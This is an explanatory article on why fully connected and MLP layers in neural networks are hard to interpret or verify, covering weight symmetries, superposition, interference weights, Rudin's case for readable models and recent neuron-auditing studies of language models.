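# Why fully connected neural network layers are hard to analyze, and how to build networks that can be analyzed

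## What a fully connected layer is and what a safety review needs to know

A fully connected layer, or dense layer, is a component of a neural network in which every output depends on every input. It takes in a list of numbers and gives out another list. To get one output, the computer multiplies each input by its own weight (a number that training sets), adds up the products, adds an offset and puts the sum through a simple curve. In symbols:

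y = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is the table of weights, b is the list of offsets, or biases, and σ is the curve, a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A common σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the curve, any stack of dense layers would be equivalent to a single one. With n inputs and m outputs, W has m × n entries, and the design doesn't require any of them to be zero.

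Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, object to the phrase "black box" because anyone who has the model can look up every weight. They say the difficulty is connecting millions or billions of weights to the things people care about. They contrast this with a linear model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. It has one weight for each input, and a reader can compare the two weights. Deep inside a network, each input to a dense layer is already a mixture of whatever the earlier layers computed, and has no name like "age" or "schooling."

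### Where the dense layers of a transformer are

Today's large language models are built on the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each block of the network reads from this vector and adds its result to it without overwriting what was there. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this keeps information from the original input accessible after dozens of layers.

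Each transformer layer has two blocks. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers write "feed-forward network") then works on each token separately, with the same weights for all of them. In its older form it consists of two dense layers, one that expands the vector and one that shrinks it back:

MLP(x) = D σ(Ux + b) + c

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes this version with ReLU as the curve and a hidden width four times the width of the residual stream. The hidden width is the length of the list in the middle. The second layer has no curve.

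Many current models use a gated form instead. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced the most popular one, SwiGLU, which drops the biases and adds a third table of weights, G:

MLP(x) = D (Swish(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The sign ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with this block. The gate makes the block somewhat harder to interpret, because two weighted sums of the inputs determine how active a hidden unit is, instead of one as in the older form. The block multiplies them, so a strongly positive gate and a negative second sum give a large negative output.

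In a model of width 4,096 with a hidden width of 16,384, U and D each have 16,384 × 4,096 entries, or about 67 million, so an ungated MLP block holds about 134 million weights. The biases add a negligible 20,000 or so. Attention uses four tables of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 67 million weights in total. *PocketLLM* (2025) gives the general formulas, 8d² for the MLP block and 4d² for attention at model width d, which put two-thirds of the layer's weights in the MLP block. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives the same share as typical of transformers. A gated block with the same hidden width would have 12d² weights, about 201 million. To match the number of weights in his comparisons, Shazeer cut the hidden width to two-thirds, here about 10,900, which brings the total back to 134 million.

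Changing one entry of the ungated block's input vector can affect all 16,384 hidden units and, through them, all 4,096 outputs. Each input entry has 16,384 routes to each output entry, which makes about 275 billion routes in the whole block. A large model has a block like this in every layer, each with different weights.

### The basic vocabulary

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block, and the block above has 16,384 of them. Each neuron's output, called its activation, is a single number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French or a sentence containing a negation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, acknowledges that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

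Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret than neurons that each stand for one feature. For example, a neuron might be active both on French text and on lists of chemical names. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

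A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. Researchers usually check such a claim by ablation, which means removing a part, or fixing its output at zero or its average value, and running the network again. If a researcher thinks a neuron detects French, but the model completes French sentences just as well without it, then either the claim is wrong or other parts do the same job. A related but less disruptive method swaps activations between two runs. Sharkey and colleagues describe copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and watching whether "Paris" changes to "Rome". This shows which parts carry the country, but not which parts determine that the answer should be a city, because that is the same in both runs.

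An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, not only its output on the test cases. Faithful explanations are hard to tell from plausible ones. A common way to interpret a neuron, or any other direction in the space of activations, is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often yields a plausible story even for an arbitrary direction. They also cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave very different meanings to the same direction, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

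Since neurons are so often polysemantic, many researchers analyze a second network instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one very wide hidden layer. Researchers feed it the activations from one point in the model and train it to reproduce them while keeping nearly all of its hidden units at zero. They hope each hidden unit will then respond to a single feature. A transcoder has the same shape, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so that a person can analyze the transcoder instead of the block. Both are replacement networks that imitate the original imperfectly.

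### Interpretation and verification

A reviewer may want to interpret a network or to verify it. Interpretation means finding out what a part of the network does. If a bank screens loan applications with a small dense network, the reviewer might ask what hidden neuron 212 responds to, and whether the network uses it as a stand-in for the applicant's ethnicity. Verification means finding out whether a given result can ever occur. The reviewer might ask whether, among all possible applicants aged 18 to 90 with incomes up to $500,000, there is any whom the network would accept at their present income but refuse at a higher one, with everything else equal. Showing that there is no such applicant requires a proof that covers every input in the set.

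Tests alone can supply that proof only if the set is small enough to try every member. Even if a million simulated applicants show no reversal, an applicant nobody simulated still might. Knowing what neuron 212 does doesn't prove the property either, though it may suggest where to look for a counterexample. Conversely, a proof about income doesn't explain what neuron 212 does, and it may be possible even if nobody understands the network.

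Verification also needs an exact statement of the property and of the set of inputs. This is simple enough for the bank but often not for a language model. For example, it is hard to see how to write "the model does not deceive its users" as a condition on the numbers that come out of the last layer. Reviewers of language models therefore rely heavily on interpretation, and some hope that it will provide part of the assurance a proof would give. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

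It seems most useful to call a network analyzable if a reviewer can establish the required facts about it with a manageable amount of effort. Whether a network is analyzable therefore depends on the question. The bank's network could be analyzable for the question about income but not for the question about ethnicity.

### Building readable models instead of explaining opaque ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that trying to explain opaque models is a mistake when the decisions are important. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes an explanation, in the usual sense, as a second model that imitates the first. If it matched the first model everywhere, nobody would need the first model. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and one that agrees with the original on 90% of cases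 is wrong on the other 10%.

Agreement on outputs is not enough either, because one model can predict another's outputs while computing them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

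Her other main claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the model let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than that. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she adds that she and her collaborators have since proved that, under quite general conditions, simple models do as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

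The usual reply is that this does not carry over to large models, because nobody has built a readable model with the same abilities. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that models built to be transparent have historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks. Sharkey and colleagues write that many attempts to train networks with readable activations have produced networks that were not competitive, and that superposition returned anyway. Rudin concedes much of this, saying in the same interview that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because it is not clear what interpretability would mean for them.

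*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) goes further and argues that the loss is unavoidable. If a complete set of human-readable rules could describe everything a language model can do, that set would amount to an expert system, a program built from handwritten rules. Expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set can exist. But this history covers only the rule sets that people managed to write, so it does not show that every readable system must be weak. A reviewer also seldom needs a complete set of rules. The bank's question about income concerns one property of the network, and a builder could guarantee that property by constraining the weights, even if the rest of the network stayed as opaque as before.

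Rudin's claim about accuracy rests on data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, and the stream of tokens that a large language model processes has no such columns. Her claim about faithfulness doesn't depend on data type or model size, so it applies in full to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about capability and think recent designs show that its trade-off with readability is avoidable. But they also note that some of these designs have results only on fairly small language models, so how much readability reduces capability at the largest scale is still an open question.

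### Who reviews frontier models, and in what order to work

In late 2026 a few outside organizations review the most capable models alongside the developers' own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the nonprofit METR would get employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture would also serve as evaluators. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Goodfire will have interpretability researchers analyse the insides of models. The outside organizations' access has limits, and when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

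A builder preparing a network for this kind of review should first identify the obstacle, since what makes a dense layer hard for a person to read may not be what makes it hard to prove things about. The builder should then audit the network's existing neurons, because some may already be readable and a new architecture might not be needed. If the audit falls short, the builder chooses a structure to impose that suits the reviewer's question, then tests whether a reviewer can answer that question with the finished network.

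## Finding what blocks interpretation in a dense layer

Researchers have proposed four obstacles to reading a dense layer: weight symmetries, superposition, computation in superposition and interference weights. A builder needs to know which ones a network has, because a remedy for one may not help with another. Every dense layer provably has weight symmetries. Mathematics also shows that a network can store features, and compute with them, in overlapping directions. But only experiments can show whether a particular trained network does so, and most experiments so far have used very small networks.

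### Weight symmetries

It helps to write the MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + c

Here w₁ is the list of input weights of neuron 1 (a row of U) and a₁ is its list of output weights (a column of D). The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping two neurons together with all their weights leaves the function unchanged. The number of possible orderings of 16,384 neurons has more than 60,000 digits, and every ordering computes the same function.

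If σ is ReLU, the scale of each neuron is arbitrary too. ReLU(αz) equals α ReLU(z) for any positive α, so multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by α and dividing its output weights by α doesn't change the network's output. Suppose a neuron has input weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and output weight 3. On the input (4, 3), its activation is 6 and it contributes 18 to the output. With input weights 20 and −10, bias 10 and output weight 0.3, its activation is 60 and it still contributes 18. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list these and other changes that preserve a network's function.

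In a gated block, Swish doesn't scale in this way, but the second weighted sum, Ux, has no activation function applied to it. Multiplying a row of U by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of D by the same number therefore leaves the block's output unchanged. The number can be negative, so even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary.

A reader can check for a symmetry by applying it and running the model again, since the outputs should agree up to rounding error. Symmetries mostly cause trouble when comparing weights. Neuron 212 in one training run may correspond to neuron 9,040 in the next, and a neuron with large input weights may matter less than one with small ones. A neuron that responds to French text still does so after reordering or rescaling, because reordering only changes its position and rescaling only changes its units.

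The residual stream has much more freedom. Every block writes to it and reads from it through tables of weights, with no curve in between. One can therefore multiply everything written to the stream by an invertible matrix M, multiply everything read from it by the inverse of M, and get an identical function with completely different coordinates. This is why there is no reason to expect coordinate 57 of the stream to mean anything. (Most transformers also normalize the vector before a block reads it, which restricts M more or less to rotations.)

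The same trick fails on neurons because σ acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Since the rotation changes the result, the individual neurons are special directions, and it makes sense to ask what each one does. Researchers call such a set of directions a privileged basis.

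Training can make the axes less arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model sometimes had extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of a token's vector should look like draws from a bell curve, whose kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) is 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

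Yet rotating the model's weights to match barely changed its loss, so the computation didn't depend on those axes. The researchers suspected that the axes came from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In it, a model with 12 million parameters had no special axes when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. An outlying coordinate in the residual stream therefore isn't necessarily a feature.

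### Superposition

If neurons are special directions, one might expect each feature to get its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to find out when this fails. It squeezes a list x of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is how much feature j leaks into the readout of feature i. Training minimizes each feature's squared error, weighted by its importance. The researchers vary sparsity, which is how often each feature is zero, from rarely to most of the time.

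In the first experiment, a small network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

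In the pentagon, five features have directions of length 1 at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The leak between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features 144° apart. If the bias is −0.31 and each feature is either 0 or 1, the outputs are as follows.

| Active features | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
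| 0° and 72° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network identifies it correctly but outputs 0.69 instead of 1. The bias cancels the leak of 0.31 into each neighbour, and ReLU removes the negative leaks. When the features at 0° and 144° are both active, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network misses both. The inactive feature between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so the network wrongly shows it as active. Five of the ten pairs fail this way.

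How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, about one in five of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. At 1%, about one in fifty do. On inputs with a single active feature, the pentagon's squared error is about 0.1, while a network that keeps two features and drops three has an average error of 0.6. So overlap reduces error when features are sparse. When all five are active, their directions cancel and the pentagon's output is zero everywhere, while the network with two dedicated directions still gets two features right.

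ReLU's nonlinearity is essential. When Elhage and colleagues trained a version of the model without it, every leak between features, positive or negative, increased the error, and the model never stored more features than it had dimensions. Larger spaces have room for far more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Testing the pentagon one feature at a time would reveal no errors. To recognise superposition, a reader should look for features that are read correctly alone but misread in certain combinations, and should try to show that there are more features than dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are not enough evidence, since a network with as many neurons as features could still spread each feature over several neurons.

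The geometry has been proved, and toy networks learn to use it, but superposition is still a hypothesis about why neurons in large language models are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) supports the hypothesis by noting that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Those directions can't all be perpendicular, so some must overlap in the residual stream. The neurons of the MLP block may still be polysemantic for a different reason, and some researchers now argue that superposition was a misdiagnosis.

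### Computation in superposition

The toy model only copies its inputs, but an MLP block has to compute new features from old ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an MLP block can compute more new features than it has neurons. The test case is computing the AND of every pair of m on-or-off features, when only a few features are on at once. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 only if both features are on. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

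Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and bias −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons that connect to both "French" and "chemistry" gives a readout of the AND of those features. If both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only "French" is on, each is active only when another feature in its subset is also on. This is rare when features are sparse, so the average is close to zero.

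The number of neurons this requires grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the input features are themselves in superposition. Errors would build up over many layers, so for deep networks Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce these errors. A width of about m^(2/3) is then enough.

These results apply to very large m. The proof for the simplest case uses about log⁸ m neurons. For 1,000 features, that is about five million neurons, ignoring constants, or ten times more than the obvious method needs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds on the number of neurons required. Storing m features can take as few as about log m neurons, but computing a chosen set of m pairwise ANDs takes around √m, which is exponentially more.

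When a layer computes in superposition as well as storing features that way, its computations share neurons. With storage alone, a reader who found the right directions could still hope that each computation had its own neuron. But when computations share neurons, no single neuron computes the AND of "French" and "chemistry". Removing one neuron makes many results slightly worse and ruins none of them, so ablating neurons one at a time reveals little.

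Hänni and colleagues also proved that one can read all the pairwise ANDs off a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. Finding a concept in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. They suggest the same caution about the features that sparse autoencoders find.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the pairwise AND task, mostly with 100 features and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron had a substantial weight from every input, typically 0.1 or −0.25, and contributed to every output, unlike in the random-subset solution, where most weights are zero. For a given pair of features, the neurons fall into four groups. Group A has positive weights from both features, C has negative weights from both, and B₁ and B₂ have one of each. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the AND is 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂), where each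 letter stands for the activation of a neuron in that group. When both features are on, A is 0.25 and the others are zero, which gives 1. When one is on, A and one of the B groups are both 0.15 and cancel. Networks with enough neurons to give every pair its own still spread each result over all of them.

Another well-known example, a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs, turned out to be misleading. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that its design had accidentally mixed other inputs into the target values, and that the network did well by learning this mixture. Without the mixing, it did no better than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest.

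In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, whereas with the usual squared error it learned only half of them. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution without shared neurons. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When they moved one function's activations onto the neurons of another, the output moved with them every time.

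The same comparison can test whether a network computes in superposition. The network should beat the best solution that gives each neuron one job, its errors should be spread evenly over the functions it computes, and its advantage should not come from a quirk of the data. Nobody seems to have shown this for a large language model. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose output hardly changes when its activations change slightly, as one would expect if later layers correct errors.

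The distribution of errors also matters for a safety review. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a vector must be for separate units to read all the pairwise ANDs from it. When very few features are active, making the expected number of errors approach zero takes twice the width needed to get every output right with high probability. This is because the outputs share the same noisy readings, so a rare input can make many of them wrong at once, and an average error rate would hide that input.

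### Interference weights

After finding all the features, someone analyzing the network would next work out the connections between them by multiplying the weights along the path from one feature to another. Researchers call the result a virtual weight, because the network doesn't store it as a separate number. In the pentagon, the virtual weights are the 25 entries of WᵀW. The network only has to copy five features, so only five of these entries are useful. The other 20 are interference weights, with values of 0.31 or −0.81. Someone who mistook them for meaningful connections would conclude that each feature strongly suppresses two others.

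A table of connections that passes through two dimensions can't equal the table for copying five features, so some of its entries must be wrong. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed how one might tell useful weights from interference weights in small networks. When they trained the same network twice from different random starting points, only the useful weights agreed between the runs. Removing a useful weight also makes the loss worse, while removing an interference weight leaves it unchanged or improves it.

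In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for interference weights in a real transformer. It has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, an MLP block with 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP block, then multiplied out every connection among input tokens, positions, features and output tokens, including those through the four attention heads. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for each parameter of the original model.

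In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, and presumably exists because the two tokens share a narrow channel with thousands of others. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't be the cause.

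The researchers scored weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the output token. Take two weights whose sources both have activation 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.02, over 4,000 times as much. A large weight can thus have almost no effect if other parts of the model have already ruled its target out. That is the case for "utions", whose effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

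A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. This is the more direct measure, but it takes a lot of compute because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers used a billion tokens to estimate the average for each weight in their samples.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and puts "E" in second place, behind "T". Sorting by size can also give sensible results. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text point to Chinese characters and punctuation. Nearly all the weights ranked highest by effectiveness are helpful, but helpful and harmful weights are mixed in the middle of the range.

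Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. A language model's loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.01 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 1%. The full model's loss on new text was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Virtual weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
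| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

Most of the virtual weights are nearly useless, but removing 85% of them still leaves 50 million, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% left about as many weights as the original model had parameters, but performance dropped badly.

A better measure of usefulness probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of the values were close enough to zero that their sign could be due to chance, but tens of percent of the weights were still helpful after the researchers excluded the statistically uncertain ones. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the benefit, and that 13.6% provide 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could have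 a different effect.

Turner and colleagues suspect that so many helpful weights remain because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For example, the model might have learned that tokens that end a word tend to come before tokens that begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, this rule takes a million token-to-token weights, each slightly helpful. It would take only one weight if the units were "ends a word" and "begins a word". Nobody has found such units for this model. A different approach is to keep most weights at zero during training, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

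The study shows that interference weights exist in one trained transformer. That they are common in large models is still a hypothesis, but a plausible one, because Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Testing each weight in a frontier model would take far too much computation, and effectiveness doesn't scale well either.

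It is also unclear whether a safety reviewer can ignore interference weights once they have been found. Olah and colleagues think a reviewer probably can for questions about a model's goals, but they aren't fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over ordinary text, so a weight that never matters on ordinary text could still matter on an input chosen by an attacker.

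## Auditing the neurons before changing the architecture

Auditing the neurons of an ordinary trained network usually takes far fewer resources than training a different kind of model. Few researchers expected such an audit to succeed until October 2026, when Nick Cammarata published an essay arguing that most neurons are readable.

Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view while working at OpenAI. He is now at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and so benefits if people believe models can be understood. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a set of podcast notes, describes Goodfire as a business that supplies software to large companies and recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering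 with Goodfire, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

### Why neurons seemed unreadable

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Neuron 4e:55 responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. In 2020 he, Chris Olah and others described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later layers could recover it. This circuit was the original example of superposition.

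The first measurements on language models were just as discouraging. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activation.

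Scores like these depend on the method as well as on the neuron. A neuron can score 0 because it has no simple description, or because it has one but the rater saw examples that didn't make it clear.

### Cammarata's argument

Cammarata thinks poor tools and a flawed architecture caused most of the confusion about InceptionV1. Researchers had relied on feature visualization, which starts from a noisy image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Because the training data contain so many cats and dogs, this process takes shortcuts, such as adding whiskers and fur even if the neuron would activate without them.

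His team adjusted the process to stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what lowers each neuron's activation. The journalist 高允毅 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!") that neuron 4e:55 now appears to detect V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, car fronts and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat all raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. Unlike "cats and cars", this description predicts how the neuron will respond to other kinds of objects, so other researchers can check it.

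The dog neurons seem to detect whether an object directly faces the camera and has two symmetrical sides, which is true of many photographs of both dogs and cars. Cammarata found no later neuron that uses the combination needed to recover a hidden car feature, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata attributes the unreadable last layer to the architecture. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

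Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features in the same neuron. 高 reports that Cammarata tested this by shrinking one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream that would let information bypass it. All ten neurons were readable. One detected curves and rings, which ten detectors for different angles had handled before, and two others detected round shapes. This counts against superposition in that layer. But curves are common in photographs, and in the toy model from the previous section, features overlapped only when they were rare. A language model would be a harder test because it has to handle many rare features.

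Cammarata proposes an explanation for why a neuron for "iy" also activates on "do it yourself" that doesn't require neurons to combine unrelated features. He calls it recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that already detects one thing extends to something closely related, then from there to something else. In this case, the neuron would have first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Researchers can test this explanation by saving copies of the network during training and checking what the neuron detects in each one.

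Neurons can also acquire unrelated uses by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Recursive generalization would be better for a reviewer than chance or superposition, because the neuron's uses would at least be related. Even then, a description of the neuron might not be useful. A reviewer who knew only that it detects "iy" would not predict its response to "do it yourself".

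The essay's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with gated MLP blocks. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these as two separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, so about 65,000 to 130,000 poles would not yet be understood.

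Cammarata describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the analyst considers. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool, which looked only at the preceding text, also reported some unrelated jobs for this neuron, but on closer inspection the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

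This suggests that automatic audits can make neurons look messier than they are. It also shows that an analyst can make them look tidier than they are, because someone who keeps looking for a connection between two uses of a neuron will often find one. Sharkey and colleagues' warning about plausible stories for arbitrary directions applies here. The best protection is to write the description down first and then test it on text the analyst hasn't seen.

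### The audit, step by step

Goodfire published such tests in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) audits Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts.

The first step in the audit is to find which activations matter. On each token, the researchers kept the strongest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, removing 92.2%, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 nats, it would have risen by 0.058 nats, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of its activations. An analyst can therefore focus on these and ignore the weak activations, which are the hardest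 to describe.

A small rise in average loss can hide serious failures, however. *Dmitry's Koan* points out that a simple table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three can account for almost all of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which might miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. Suppose that removing weak activations ruins the model's predictions on one token in 10,000, adding 10 nats to the loss each time. The average loss would rise by just 0.001 nats. If those tokens determine whether the model follows a dangerous instruction, a reviewer would give them much more weight than the average does.

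Next, the researchers group each neuron's strong activations by role. They trace which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later parts of the network used it, then cluster the activations with similar circuits. They call each cluster a mode. This method can group texts that look unrelated when the neuron does the same job in each. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had already used circuits to split polysemantic neurons into purer features.

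Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. The others have a few modes. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

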